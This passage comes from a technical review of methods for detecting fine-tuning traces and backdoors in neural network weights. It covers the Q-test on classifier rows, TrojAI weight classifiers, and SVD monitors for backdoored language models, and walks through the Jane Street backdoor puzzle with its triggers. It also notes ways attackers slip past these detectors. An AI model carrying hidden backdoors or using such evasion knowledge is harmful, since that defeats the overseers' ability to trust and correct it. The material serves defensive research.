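The Mistral adapters do not have this problem, since an adapter contains only the change in weights, but they may have a similar one. In LoRA training, $B$ usually starts at zero and $A$ at random values. If all 500 adapters started from the same random $A$, they would share its 16 starting rows, and subtracting one average row would not remove them. PCA might then find about 16 shared directions in $A$ that have nothing to do with what the models learned.

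The third control is evidence that shared starting values are not the full explanation, because 50 adapters should have been enough to find 16 starting rows, yet performance kept improving up to at least 250. Shared starting values also would not explain common directions in $B$. Kaushik and colleagues note that analysing the product $BA$ would avoid the ambiguity in how an adapter is stored.

Even the right kind of centring does not remove directions of variation that the copies share. Suppose fine-tuning moves three copies along the same pattern $D$, by $1D$, $2D$ and $3D$. Subtracting the average, $2D$, leaves $-D$, 0 and $D$. All the variance lies along $D$, and the copies differ only in their scores, which are −1, 0 and 1.

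### Where the trace of one copy lies

Copies can therefore share a few directions and still differ greatly. Kaushik and colleagues rebuild a model from the shared directions using that model's own scores, which contain whatever distinguishes it from the others.

The scores do not always capture everything a model has learned. Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt eight image classifiers, each fine-tuned for a different task, from shared directions and each model's own scores. The rebuilt models kept 83.5% of the original accuracy on average. They kept more than 98% on photographs of scenes, but only 66% on one set of satellite images and 61% on traffic signs. Some of what those last two models had learned must lie in the directions that the method discarded.

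Dravid and colleagues found a similar pattern. The first few components described broad variation among all the people, but it took more than 100 components to capture a goatee and thousands to capture a recognisable individual. Traces of one model's training may therefore be found in the lower-ranked components that Kaushik and colleagues mostly treat as noise.

A model's main directions can also reflect how much data it was fine-tuned on. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) compared language models fine-tuned from the same base on 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of Alpaca, a set of instructions with example answers. A measure of how well the models' main directions lined up could distinguish the amounts of training data, while measures based on the size of the weights could not.

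## Backdoor traces in the last layer of a classifier

Analysts can compare fine-tuned copies of a model weight by weight because the neurons stay in the same order. A classifier's last layer has one row of weights for each class, so analysts can also check within a single network whether one class's row differs from the others. The columns follow the arbitrary order of the neurons in the layer below, but the sum of a row does not depend on that order.

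In *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021) used these sums to look for backdoors in classifiers. They considered backdoors that make a network assign any input containing the trigger to one class, called the target class. Their test uses only the weights of the last layer and requires no images or other data.

### How weight builds up in one row

The last layer receives a list of features, $\mathbf{z}$, from the layers below. It multiplies them by each class's row of weights to get a score for that class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. With the usual measure of error, one training step on one image changes the row of class $i$ by

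$$\Delta\mathbf{w}_i=\eta\,(y_i-\hat y_i)\,\mathbf{z}.$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the probability the network gives to class $i$, $y_i$ is 1 for the image's labelled class and 0 for every other, and $\eta$ is the step size. The bracket is positive only for the labelled class, so each row gains multiples of the features of images labelled with its class and loses multiples of the features of all other images.

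In many networks the features have just passed through a ReLU, so none of them is negative, and every gain raises the row's sum while every loss lowers it. The training images that contain the trigger come from all classes and keep many of the features of their original class, but they all carry the label of the target class. The target row therefore gains weight from the features of every class, while each other row gains only from those of its own class. For this reason, Fields and colleagues expected the target row to have the largest sum.

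Suppose a triggered image of a stop sign has the features (2, 0, 1), and the network gives probabilities of 0.8 to "stop", 0.1 to the target class and 0.1 to a third class. Ignoring the step size, the sum of the target row rises by 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while the sums for "stop" and the third class fall by 2.4 and 0.3.

The changes cancel out because the labels and the probabilities both sum to one, so if the target row rises, the others should fall on average. Fields and colleagues saw this in two speech-recognition networks with backdoors. The average weight of the target row was higher than in a clean network, and the averages of all the other rows were lower.

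The argument predicts the direction of the shift but not its size, so tests on real networks are needed to show whether the target row stands out from the ordinary variation between classes.

### Dixon's Q-test

Dixon's Q-test is a method from 1950 for finding a single outlier in a small sample. Fields and colleagues apply it as follows.

1. Add up the weights in each class's row. (They use averages, which give the same result because all rows are equally long.)
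2. Put the sums in order, from $s_{\min}$ to $s_{\max}$, and call the second largest $s_2$.
3. Divide the gap between the two largest sums by the whole range:

$$Q=\frac{s_{\max}-s_2}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}.$$

4. If $Q$ is above a threshold, flag the network as suspicious. The class with the largest sum is the suspected target.

Suppose a network with eight classes has sums of −3, −2, −2, −1, 0, 0, 1 and 7. The gap between the two largest sums is 6 and the range is 10, so $Q$ is 0.6. This is above the published threshold of 0.468 for eight values at 90% confidence, so the test flags the network as suspicious. If the largest sum were 3 instead of 7, $Q$ would be 0.33 and the network would pass.

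The published thresholds assume that the values follow a bell curve, but the values for a clean network's rows may not. The natural variation between rows depends on the architecture and the dataset, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US government's TrojAI programme on backdoor detection. The report suggests setting the threshold from a large collection of clean and backdoored networks, where one is available.

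### Detection rates and false alarms

The largest test by Fields and colleagues used 174 backdoored and 502 clean image classifiers from TrojAI. The networks belonged to seven families of architecture, including ResNet, DenseNet, MobileNet and VGG. The trigger was either a small coloured polygon or a photo filter applied to the whole image. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more backdoors:

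| Trigger | Clean networks flagged | Backdoored networks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Polygon | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| Polygon | 3.8% | 2% |
| Polygon | 1.0% | 8.0% |
| Photo filter | 24.3% | 9.3% |
| Photo filter | 9.0% | 16.3% |
| Photo filter | 4.0% | 19.7% |

According to the paper's introduction, the test detects 98% of backdoored networks with under 4% false alarms. These figures show that this is true only of the polygon networks. In the text, the test is also reported to miss 2% of the filter networks at a false-alarm rate of 9%, but the paper's table of rates gives 16.3%. The table seems more reliable, because its false-alarm rates fit those for the polygon networks.

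Fields and colleagues chose these thresholds using the same networks on which they measured the error rates, so the rates may be slightly higher on other networks. Even a 3.8% false-alarm rate is a problem when backdoors are rare. If one network in 100 had a polygon backdoor, a screen of 10,000 networks would correctly flag 98 and wrongly flag about 376, so only about one in five flagged networks would have a backdoor.

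Results were cleaner when all the classifiers shared one architecture. Fields and colleagues trained 20 clean and 40 backdoored classifiers on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic sign images in 43 classes, and $Q$ separated the two groups without error. They also checked whether the test was just picking out the class with the most training images. The target row was a clear outlier whether the target class had 210 training images or 2,250.

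The test also identified the target class in two face-recognition and two speech-recognition networks that other researchers had released with backdoors. The backdoors came from TrojanNN, a more sophisticated attack that starts from an already trained network.

### Where the trace is missing

The test failed on a network that estimates a person's age. The target row's average was higher than in the clean version, as expected from the mechanism, but it had started unusually low, and the increase was too small to make the row an outlier. An analyst with the clean version could have seen the increase, but the Q-test compares only the rows of one network.

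The trace also tends to be weaker when a smaller share of the training images contains the trigger. The correlation between that share and $Q$ was 0.27 for polygons and 0.51 for filters. A trigger that works on only some classes should also leave a weaker trace, because the target row would collect features from fewer classes. Fields and colleagues analyzed only triggers that work on every class.

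A more basic limit is that features must not be negative, because adding a negative feature to a row can lower the row's sum. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes architectures whose last layer receives non-negative features from those where normalisation produces features of both signs. It also argues that a test based on one statistic can be unreliable, because a backdoor can change the length of the target row, some of its weights or the bias.

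Their alternative is to feed random features directly into the last layer and see whether one class gets unusually strong responses. They use values between 0 and 1 for non-negative architectures and a bell curve centred on zero for the others. For a single linear layer, the average response of class $i$ is

$$b_i+\tfrac12\sum_j w_{ij}\quad\text{in the first case, and}\quad b_i\quad\text{in the second.}$$

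The first expression contains the row sum, so this method includes much of the older test. In the second expression the row sum disappears, and the weights affect only how widely the responses vary. Yu and colleagues report detecting 99% of more than 6,000 backdoored image classifiers and falsely flagging 2.1% of more than 700 clean ones.

In *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024) looked for the trace in language models that classify computer code. They fine-tuned nine pretrained models to recognise either defective code or pairs of code snippets that do the same thing. In plots of the last layer's weights, the target class showed no shift relative to the other class in any backdoored model.

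Hussain and colleagues suggest that large models spread the backdoor over many weights, and that triggers in code need only small changes. The first explanation does not fit one of their experiments. They froze everything except the last layer, so any backdoor had to be there, and still saw no shift in models whose triggers worked more than 60% of the time. A simpler explanation would be that the features have both signs, because the target row could then learn to respond to the trigger without its average rising.

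Both tasks also had only two classes, which rules out the Q-test. With two rows, the second largest sum is also the smallest, so $Q$ is always 1.

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, instead measured how closely the output weights of the early layers line up with each class's row in the last layer, then checked whether one class stood out. This easily detected WaNet and BPP, two attacks that make subtle changes across the whole image. It did not work for attacks that add a visible patch. These include TrojanNN, which the row sums had revealed in face-recognition networks, so a network that passes one test may still fail the other.

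Fields and colleagues also found that an attacker who knows about their test can train a network to pass it. Doing so lowered the accuracy of their traffic-sign networks from 97.6% to 95.8% and left a different irregularity in the target row.

### Fitting a classifier to labelled networks

The row-sum test uses one statistic chosen in advance. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) instead uses networks labelled clean or backdoored to determine which weights matter. It treats each network as a point, as in the study of small recurrent networks, and looks for a flat boundary between the two groups.

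Where all the networks descended from one pretrained model, they first subtracted that model's weights. They also divided each layer's weights by their standard deviation. Subtraction alone moves every point by the same amount, so it cannot make the groups easier to separate with a flat boundary, but it helped when combined with the rescaling.

Next they selected the 25 weight arrays that best distinguished the two groups on held-out networks. From these they took the 1,000 weights that were most informative on their own and fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies each weight by a learned number, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

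They measured success by the AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a random backdoored network a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Choosing 1,000 weights out of millions makes it easy to mistake chance for a backdoor trace. Even if ten million weights contained no information about whether a network was backdoored, about 1,000 of them would have an AUC above roughly 0.8 or below roughly 0.2 on a set of 25 clean and 25 backdoored networks. Only results on networks that were not used to select the weights count as evidence.

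TrojAI provided such a test. In each round, teams received labelled networks and submitted detectors, which the organisers ran on networks the teams had not seen. The table compares the linear classifier with the best competing entry that Huster and colleagues found on the leaderboard. It also includes a method from the final report that fits a classifier to summary statistics of each layer, such as means, norms and singular values. Singular values have the advantage that reordering a layer's rows or columns does not change them.

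| Round | Task of the networks | Linear classifier | Summary statistics | Best competing entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | – | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | 0.99 | – | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

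The linear classifier generally needed about 50 labelled networks of the same architecture. In round 9, which had only about 23 for each combination of task and architecture, many classifiers performed poorly. With more training networks, they averaged an AUC of 0.77.

### Networks trained another way

In round 13, the test networks had different triggers and came from a different distribution than the training networks. The linear classifier did little better than guessing, and it often assigned a high probability to the wrong answer. Its cross-entropy, which rises with such errors, was 1.14. Assigning every network a 50% probability of having a backdoor would have scored 0.69.

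A change of trigger alone was less of a problem. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, with two kinds of trigger. Detectors trained on one kind had an AUC between 0.83 and 1.0 on the other. But the dataset and architecture stayed the same, so this was an easier test than round 13.

These detectors worked only after Huster and colleagues had sorted each array of weights from smallest to largest. After sorting, the hundredth number is the hundredth smallest weight, whichever neuron it belongs to, so the order of the neurons no longer matters. Without sorting, the AUC ranged from 0.45 to 0.63. The effect of sorting in other networks depended largely on how they had started:

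| Networks | Starting weights | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformer, traffic signs | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| MobileNet, round 11 | Pretrained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| ResNet, round 11 | Pretrained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Vision transformer, round 11 | Pretrained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

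Permutation symmetry explains the contrast. Sorting removes noise from separately trained networks, but in fine-tuned ones it discards useful information about position.

However, unsorted weights were enough for the CIFAR-100 networks and for the reinforcement-learning networks of round 14, which also started from random weights. Some traces may lie in weights whose order is fixed, as with the small recurrent networks.

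### What the TrojAI programme concluded

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when labelled reference networks are available. They write that the traces become "statistically insignificant" on large models. They describe trigger inversion, which searches for an input that activates the backdoor, as arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as models grew. It takes far more computation but can produce the trigger itself, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability that a backdoor exists.

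In one of their experiments, which kept the dataset and trigger fixed, weight-based detection became less accurate as the networks grew. They caution that larger networks also yield more statistics, so the detector needs more labelled examples to avoid overfitting. Backdoors may also be easier to detect in a ResNet than in a VGG network of similar size.

They also found that spare capacity helps to hide a backdoor. A large network trained on a simple task has many weights it does not need, and small changes to these are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The same spare capacity complicated the comparison of image filters.

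Most TrojAI rounds based on large models used fine-tuned copies, which the programme found much easier to analyse from their weights than networks trained from scratch. An analyst who does not know the base model loses that advantage. Detectors of all kinds also tended to be specific to the round they were built for, and many were very sensitive to changes in learning rate or length of training. High competition scores are therefore a poor guide to how a detector would perform on an unfamiliar network from the internet.

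### A derived statistic, a fitted classifier and a plot

The row-sum test measures every network along the same direction, which gives each feature equal weight. Fields and colleagues derived this direction from how training works, before looking at the networks. An analyst can therefore apply the test to a single network and, when it fails, use the derivation to find possible reasons to check, such as features of both signs. A high $Q$ shows only that one row is unusual, and some clean networks also have unusual rows.

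A classifier fitted to labelled networks has no such derivation. Huster and colleagues had expected backdoored networks to have larger weights, because they react strongly to a small trigger. In round 11, the average size of the weights did not separate backdoored networks from clean ones at all. But a random forest that used the size of each layer's weights separately was right 64% of the time, and they had no good explanation for this. High accuracy on held-out networks shows that the two groups differ, but the difference could come from something other than the backdoor, such as longer training.

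*Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, also separates tests of a specific weight statistic from classifiers trained on clean and poisoned models. Some methods fall between the two. *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks* (2022) proposes estimating the typical distribution of weights from clean networks alone and flagging any network improbable under it. This avoids guessing what a backdoor looks like, but it could also flag a clean network trained in an unusual way.

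PCA uses neither labels nor an assumption about how a backdoor changes the weights. A PCA plot would reveal a shifted row only if the shift were large compared with the other variation between rows, and a point could stand apart for reasons other than a backdoor. Factoring the weights can still be a useful first step. In *Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization*, Hossain and Oates (2022) extract features from the weights with independent vector analysis, another method that splits data into components, and then use a trained classifier to decide whether the network has a backdoor.

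## Changes to the weights of fine-tuned language models

The linear classifiers in the TrojAI competition generally needed about 50 labelled networks. Someone who downloads a single fine-tuned language model has no such collection, but can often download its base model too. An SVD of the difference between the two models' weights gives ranked directions without any labels.

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use these directions to monitor a model while it answers users. Companies often release a model's weights but keep its training data private. Analysts can still study the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, but these reveal only the behaviour that the analysts' own inputs bring out. An analyst who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger is unlikely to have inputs that contain it.

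### A change with a single direction

When a layer's weight matrix receives an activation $\mathbf{a}$, fine-tuning changes the output by

$$W_{\text{post}}\,\mathbf{a}-W_{\text{base}}\,\mathbf{a}=\Delta W\mathbf{a}=\sum_i \sigma_i\,(\mathbf{v}_i^{\top}\mathbf{a})\,\mathbf{u}_i.$$

Each term moves the output along $\mathbf{u}_i$, in proportion to how far the activation points along the paired input direction, $\mathbf{v}_i$.

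Suppose a layer has three inputs and three outputs, and the base version passes its input on unchanged. The third input is 1 when the text contains a trigger and 0 otherwise. Fine-tuning adds

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&6\\0&0&8\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}=10\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix has rank one, so a single pair of directions describes it completely. The SVD returns the output direction $\mathbf{u}=(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ with a singular value of 10. The table shows what happens to one input with and without the trigger. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

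| Input | Base output | Fine-tuned output | Cosine of fine-tuned output with $\mathbf{u}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −3, 0), no trigger | (4, −3, 0) | (4, −3, 0) | 0 |
| (4, −3, 1), trigger | (4, −3, 1) | (10, 5, 1) | 0.89 |

The base output for the triggered input is also perpendicular to $\mathbf{u}$, so the alignment comes entirely from the added weights. For any input, those weights can move the output only along $\mathbf{u}$. An analyst can therefore find this direction from the two weight matrices and watch for activations that align with it, without having seen the trigger.

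A high similarity does not prove that the trigger is present. The input (3, 4, 0) contains no trigger, but its output lies exactly along $\mathbf{u}$ in both models. The analyst also needs to know which similarities are normal for a given direction.

### Setting a normal range

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Every layer adds to these numbers through two weight matrices. One is at the end of the attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and the other is at the end of the MLP block, which processes each token separately. Zhong and Raghunathan take the SVD of the change in each matrix and keep the 20 strongest output directions, which gives 1,120 directions to monitor in a model with 28 layers.

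While the model handles ordinary requests, the monitor records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between any token's activation and each direction. It flags a new input if any token's similarity to a direction falls outside that direction's range, then widens the range to include the new value.

False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more traffic. If ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the $n$th has at most a $2/n$ chance of setting a new high or low on a given direction. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about $2t/n$. For 1,120 directions, this bound falls below 1% only after 224,000 inputs. The actual rate should fall faster if the same unusual inputs tend to set records on many directions at once.

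If the range is widened after every flag, the monitor may miss a trigger it has caught before, because that trigger may now fall within the range. Zhong and Raghunathan report detection rates for triggers that are new to the monitor. An operator could choose not to widen the range for confirmed attacks, but would first have to tell them from false alarms.

### Detection rates

Zhong and Raghunathan tested models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They used ten models that other researchers had published and trained the rest themselves. They used two collections of chat conversations, WildChat and UltraChat, to set the normal ranges.

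| How the backdoor was trained | Models | Triggered completions flagged | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank adapters, five kinds of trigger | 5 | 67–100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Full fine-tuning, three kinds of trigger | 45 | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with poisoned feedback | 5 | 99.8% on average | 0.7% |

The first version of the paper covered 13 backdoored models and reported that the method flagged between 44% and 100% of triggered completions, with false alarms below 1.2% on benign data. The latest version gives a range of 93% to 100% across nine set-ups, although its table includes the 67% result. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this exception to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the chats used to set the normal ranges. They repeated the run with different trigger words and got a much better result.

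That exception shows a general weakness of the method, which needs no examples of attacks but does need ordinary text free of them. If the trigger consists of everyday words, that text may contain it, so the normal range may already include its effect.

In the model with the common trigger words, the monitor flagged only 27% of prompts before the answer began, and the other detections came during the answer. In most of the other set-ups, it flagged nearly every triggered prompt before the answer began.

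Zhong and Raghunathan also tested three models that had undergone unlearning, which is further training to make a model forget a topic. They tested whether the monitor could detect questions about the forgotten topic, which have no fixed trigger phrase. It flagged 91% of completions for a model trained to forget Harry Potter and 95.42% for one trained to scramble its own processing of harmful content, but only 36.21% for a model trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity. The false alarm rate on ordinary chats was at most 1.79%. The low detection rate for the third model shows that the method does not reliably extend to every broad change in behaviour.

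### PCA of activations

PCA can also be applied to activations instead of weights, and Zhong and Raghunathan compared the two approaches on one of the models trained with poisoned feedback. They took 313 harmful prompts and had GPT-4.1, another language model, write a similarly worded harmless prompt for each. They recorded the activations after every layer at the point where the answer begins, and joined each prompt's activations into one long row.

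With 313 triggered prompts added to the 626 originals, the first two components separated the prompts with the trigger from those without. With only ten triggered prompts, they did not. The trigger had the same effect on each prompt in both cases, but it contributed much less to the total variance in the second. If a trigger moves an activation by a distance $d$ along one direction, and a share $p$ of the prompts contain it, it adds

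$$p(1-p)\,d^2$$

to the variance along that direction. This is $0.22\,d^2$ for 313 prompts out of 939 but only $0.015\,d^2$ for ten out of 636, about 14 times less. The contrast between harmful and harmless prompts stays large in both sets and can easily take over the leading components.

Zhong and Raghunathan cite a similar result from AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in activations. The F1 score combines the share of real cases found with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. PCA scored 0.695 when half of the examples contained the concept, but only 0.038 when 1% did.

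Computing the SVD of a weight difference requires no triggered prompts. In the same model, one direction from the fifth layer's attention matrix cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the prompts were harmful. It was the twelfth strongest direction in that matrix, so an analyst who kept only the top two or three would have discarded it.

The comparison is somewhat uneven, however, because the PCA plots show only the first two components of the activations, while the weight direction is one of 40 from that layer alone. A later component of the activations might also separate the ten prompts. An analyst can get the list of directions from the weights, but needs either triggered prompts or an alarm on live traffic to identify which one belongs to the backdoor.

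Activations can also be compared between models without PCA. On the five models trained with poisoned feedback, a detector based on the size of activation differences detected 11.5% to 97.4% of triggered prompts at a false-alarm rate of 2%. The weight directions detected at least 98.7% in every model, with false alarms below 2%. The activation detector did almost as well on two of the five models, so activation methods can work without known triggers, but less consistently.

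### Leaving out the base model

Zhong and Raghunathan also applied the SVD to the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base model's weights. Detection was perfect for some models and near random for others.

A likely reason is the size of the change relative to the existing weights. In the rank-one example, the base layer had a strength of 1 in every direction and fine-tuning added a direction with strength 10, so an SVD of the fine-tuned layer would put the new direction first. If the base layer had many directions with strengths above 100, they would fill the top 20 and the monitor would miss the new one. This second case is a real concern because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little. An analyst who doesn't know the base model therefore cannot assume that the strongest directions came from fine-tuning.

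### Comparing OLMo's directions with its training data

The same directions can help an analyst find out what fine-tuning taught a model that has no known backdoor. Zhong and Raghunathan collected the transcripts with the highest and lowest similarity to each direction and looked for a common theme. For the model trained to forget Harry Potter, many of these transcripts were about Harry Potter.

Zhong and Raghunathan then ran a million transcripts through three public chat models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, GPT-5.1 summarised the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring transcripts in at most ten words, and the researchers counted keywords in the summaries. "Emoji" appeared in the summaries for 26 directions in Qwen, one in OLMo and two in Llama.

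These summaries could be wrong, because a language model can find a theme in almost any 20 texts. OLMo's developers had published its fine-tuning data, so Zhong and Raghunathan could use that data to check the summaries. They sampled 3,000 examples from each of the two fine-tuning datasets, one of example answers and one of preferences between answers, and had GPT-4o-mini label the topics.

| Topic | Share of OLMo's example answers | Share of its preference data | Directions with a matching summary |
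|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | 0.13% | 0.07% | 1 |
| Poetry | 0.97% | 1.27% | 3 |
| Chinese ideology | 0.10% | 0.13% | 0 |
| Prompts for Midjourney, an image generator | 0.10% | 0.13% | 3 |
| Mathematics | 4.84% | 7.74% | 15 |

Rare topics had few directions, as expected. The Midjourney result is the most useful, because the training data did contain Midjourney prompts and few people would have guessed that a general chat model had learned from them. But the number of directions only roughly matched how common a topic was. Midjourney prompts had three directions and Chinese ideology had none, though both were equally rare, at three or four examples per sample. Political content made up between 1.74% and 3.74% of the data and had no directions.

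Zhong and Raghunathan reply that training on a topic need not change a model's behaviour much. OLMo's training data included plenty of mathematics, but the model solved only 8.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, while a Llama model solved 80.6%. Their explanation is reasonable, but it makes the check harder to fail, because any topic without directions can be counted as one the model did not learn.

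They therefore recommend testing the model's behaviour as the main check. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The method correctly identified Qwen as the model that used emoji most often, but it ranked the other two in the wrong order, since OLMo had fewer emoji directions than Llama but used emoji more often.

In every model, the word "multilingual" appeared in the summaries for 47% to 67% of the directions. This may be due more to the transcripts, which were in many languages, than to fine-tuning. Summarising the extreme transcripts for random directions would show how often a theme appears by chance.

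### The Jane Street puzzle

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street released four language models with secret backdoors and invited the public to find them. This was a harder test than those in which researchers plant the backdoor themselves and know what they are looking for. The warm-up model was a fine-tuned copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The other three were copies of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, far too many for a home computer. Participants could send prompts to the large models over the internet and request their activations, or download the weights.

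In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, a participant subtracted the base model's weights from the warm-up model's and found that only the MLP layers had changed. In the SVD of the change, one singular value was far larger than the rest, which suggested a narrow, targeted edit.

This does not mean that the change had rank one. In *Warmup task*, a discussion thread on the puzzle, fremko estimated a rank above 64 for the same model. Rank counts every nonzero singular value, however small, so a change with one singular value of 10 and 70 of 0.5 has rank 71, even though the first direction holds 85% of its squared size. Rounding the weights when saving them would also add many tiny singular values.

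The dominant singular value showed that the edit was concentrated, but not what it did. To find out, participants exaggerated it:

$$W(\alpha)=W_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,\Delta W.$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the base model, and setting it to 1 gives the warm-up model. At about 5, the model began to spell out the digits of the golden ratio in English, whatever the prompt. At 10, it produced gibberish. The participant guessed that the trigger was also mathematical, tried prompts about other famous constants, and found that the unamplified model gave the golden ratio when asked for digits of pi.

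Exaggerating the change also brought out behaviour other than the backdoor. Another participant in the thread found that, at an $\alpha$ of about 2, the model claimed to be Claude, a model made by Anthropic. fremko thought this was a side effect of fine-tuning on text that Claude had written, and Jane Street later listed the "hello claude" behaviour among the false positives.

### How exact the trigger was

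*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* summarises an update that Jane Street published after the contest. The intended trigger for the warm-up model was the first 15 digits of pi, but general mentions of pi often worked too. About 15 people had found this backdoor.

One participant then tested the official trigger and reported the results in ricsonc's *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*, the organisers' help thread. Six versions of pi, 11 to 16 digits long, produced the golden ratio in only 8 of about 1,200 randomly sampled answers, and never when the model always chose its most likely next token. Casual mentions of pi worked better. The participant suspected that changes to MLP layers alone can't reliably teach a model to recognise an exact string, because by that point the model represents the idea of pi rather than its digits.

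The weight change was a more accurate guide to what the model had learned than its makers' intentions were. It indicated a broad link between pi and the golden ratio, which matched the model's behavior. The participant who wrote the first account had spent a long time looking for a more specific trigger, because they assumed that so many prompts should not have worked.

### Reading tokens off a direction

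Exaggerating the change in the large models would have been too expensive for the participant. After weeks of making no progress with prompts and activations, they examined the weights on the last day of the contest. Only matrices in the attention blocks had changed.

This analysis used the input directions from the SVD instead of the output directions that Zhong and Raghunathan monitor. Each token enters the model as a list of numbers called an embedding. Comparing every embedding with a layer's strongest input direction ranks the tokens by how strongly the changed weights respond to them. This ranking doesn't require running the model on any text.

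The large models have 61 layers, so the participant first compared the directions in different layers. In the first large model, layers 3, 4 and 5 had similar directions, and tokens containing "O" or ".O" ranked high in all three. The participant gave these tokens to Gemini, Google's language model, which after a few rounds suggested Conway's Game of Life. In this game, whether a cell on a grid is alive in the next step depends on how many of its neighbours are alive.

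When the participant entered a 3×3 grid of "O" and "." characters, the model counted each cell's live neighbours and returned the next board. Both boards shown in the account are correct. In the participant's simple control tests, the second large model treated the same grid as a drawing, and the first model no longer returned the next board when the prompt began with "Solve this:" or used "X" instead of "O". Jane Street confirmed in an update that a Game of Life board was the official trigger.

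Analysing the weights produced a short list of odd tokens, but recognising the game took further guesswork. The participant gave similar tokens to Claude and ChatGPT, and neither found the pattern. The method had also worked poorly on the warm-up model, where most of the top-ranked tokens looked like junk.

It did not solve the second and third large models either. According to Jane Street's update, three people found the full trigger and behaviour of the first large model, but nobody fully identified those of the other two. This contradicts Kruger's (2026) earlier claim, in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, to have solved all three.

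### A convincing theme that was wrong

Another team, of two participants, applied an SVD to the same models and reached a different conclusion. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes the changes to one attention matrix as approximately rank one, with the first direction holding 60% to 83% of the squared size. The team compared the first input direction in each layer with the tokens. For late layers, they used the matrix that turns the model's final activations into words, because activations there no longer resemble the embeddings.

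In the first large model, the top tokens in several late layers were about clean energy and the climate, including "renewable", "atmospheric" and "temperatures". In the second model, they were about mathematics, including "Riemann" and "theorems". In one layer of the third, they were about refusal. The team found these themes coherent and thought they were important, but the first model's official backdoor was the Game of Life, which is unrelated to clean energy.

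Even a random direction has some token closest to it. The activations of these models have 7,168 dimensions and the vocabulary has about 130,000 tokens, so if the token embeddings pointed in unrelated directions, the closest token to a random direction would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.05. Related words tend to have similar embeddings, so the next few tokens could easily share the top token's subject. Comparing the list with one for a random direction would show how much of the apparent theme came from the vocabulary itself.

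The team later suspected that each backdoor made its model repeat one word endlessly: "ODE" in the first model, "Secret" in the second and "REF" in the third. They used an automated search to find inputs that produced these repetitions. As a control, they searched for inputs that would make one model repeat another model's word, or make the original DeepSeek-V3 repeat any of the three, and found no reliable ones. The repetitions therefore seemed to depend on each model's fine-tuning. However, "ODE" was not the first model's official backdoor, so a behaviour can be specific to a fine-tuned model without being the backdoor its makers planted.

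*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes the same difficulty in an investigation that relied mainly on comparing the models' outputs. Starting a conversation with certain harmless phrases made the first large model write less secure password code. The effect was repeatable and disappeared after small changes to the phrase, roughly as expected of a backdoor, but it was not the official backdoor. The most promising lead for the second model failed when the same prompt had the same effect on the first.

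Comparing models in a similar way might help with the weights. The second team reports that the changes were highly correlated across the three large models, even though each was supposed to have a different backdoor. In all three, the largest change was in the first layer, and the token closest to its main direction was the marker that opens the assistant's turn. That marker appears in every chat, so the strongest direction may describe something common to all three training runs. Subtracting the average of the three changes, as one would when comparing many fine-tuned copies, would remove the shared part and might make the differences between the backdoors rank higher among the directions.

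## When a real trace is too weak for PCA to show

In the warm-up model of the Jane Street puzzle, one direction of change was far stronger than the rest. A weaker change may leave no such direction. PCA finds directions of above-average variance even in random weights, so it can reveal a real trace only if the trace's variance exceeds what chance would produce.

### The noise edge and the detection threshold

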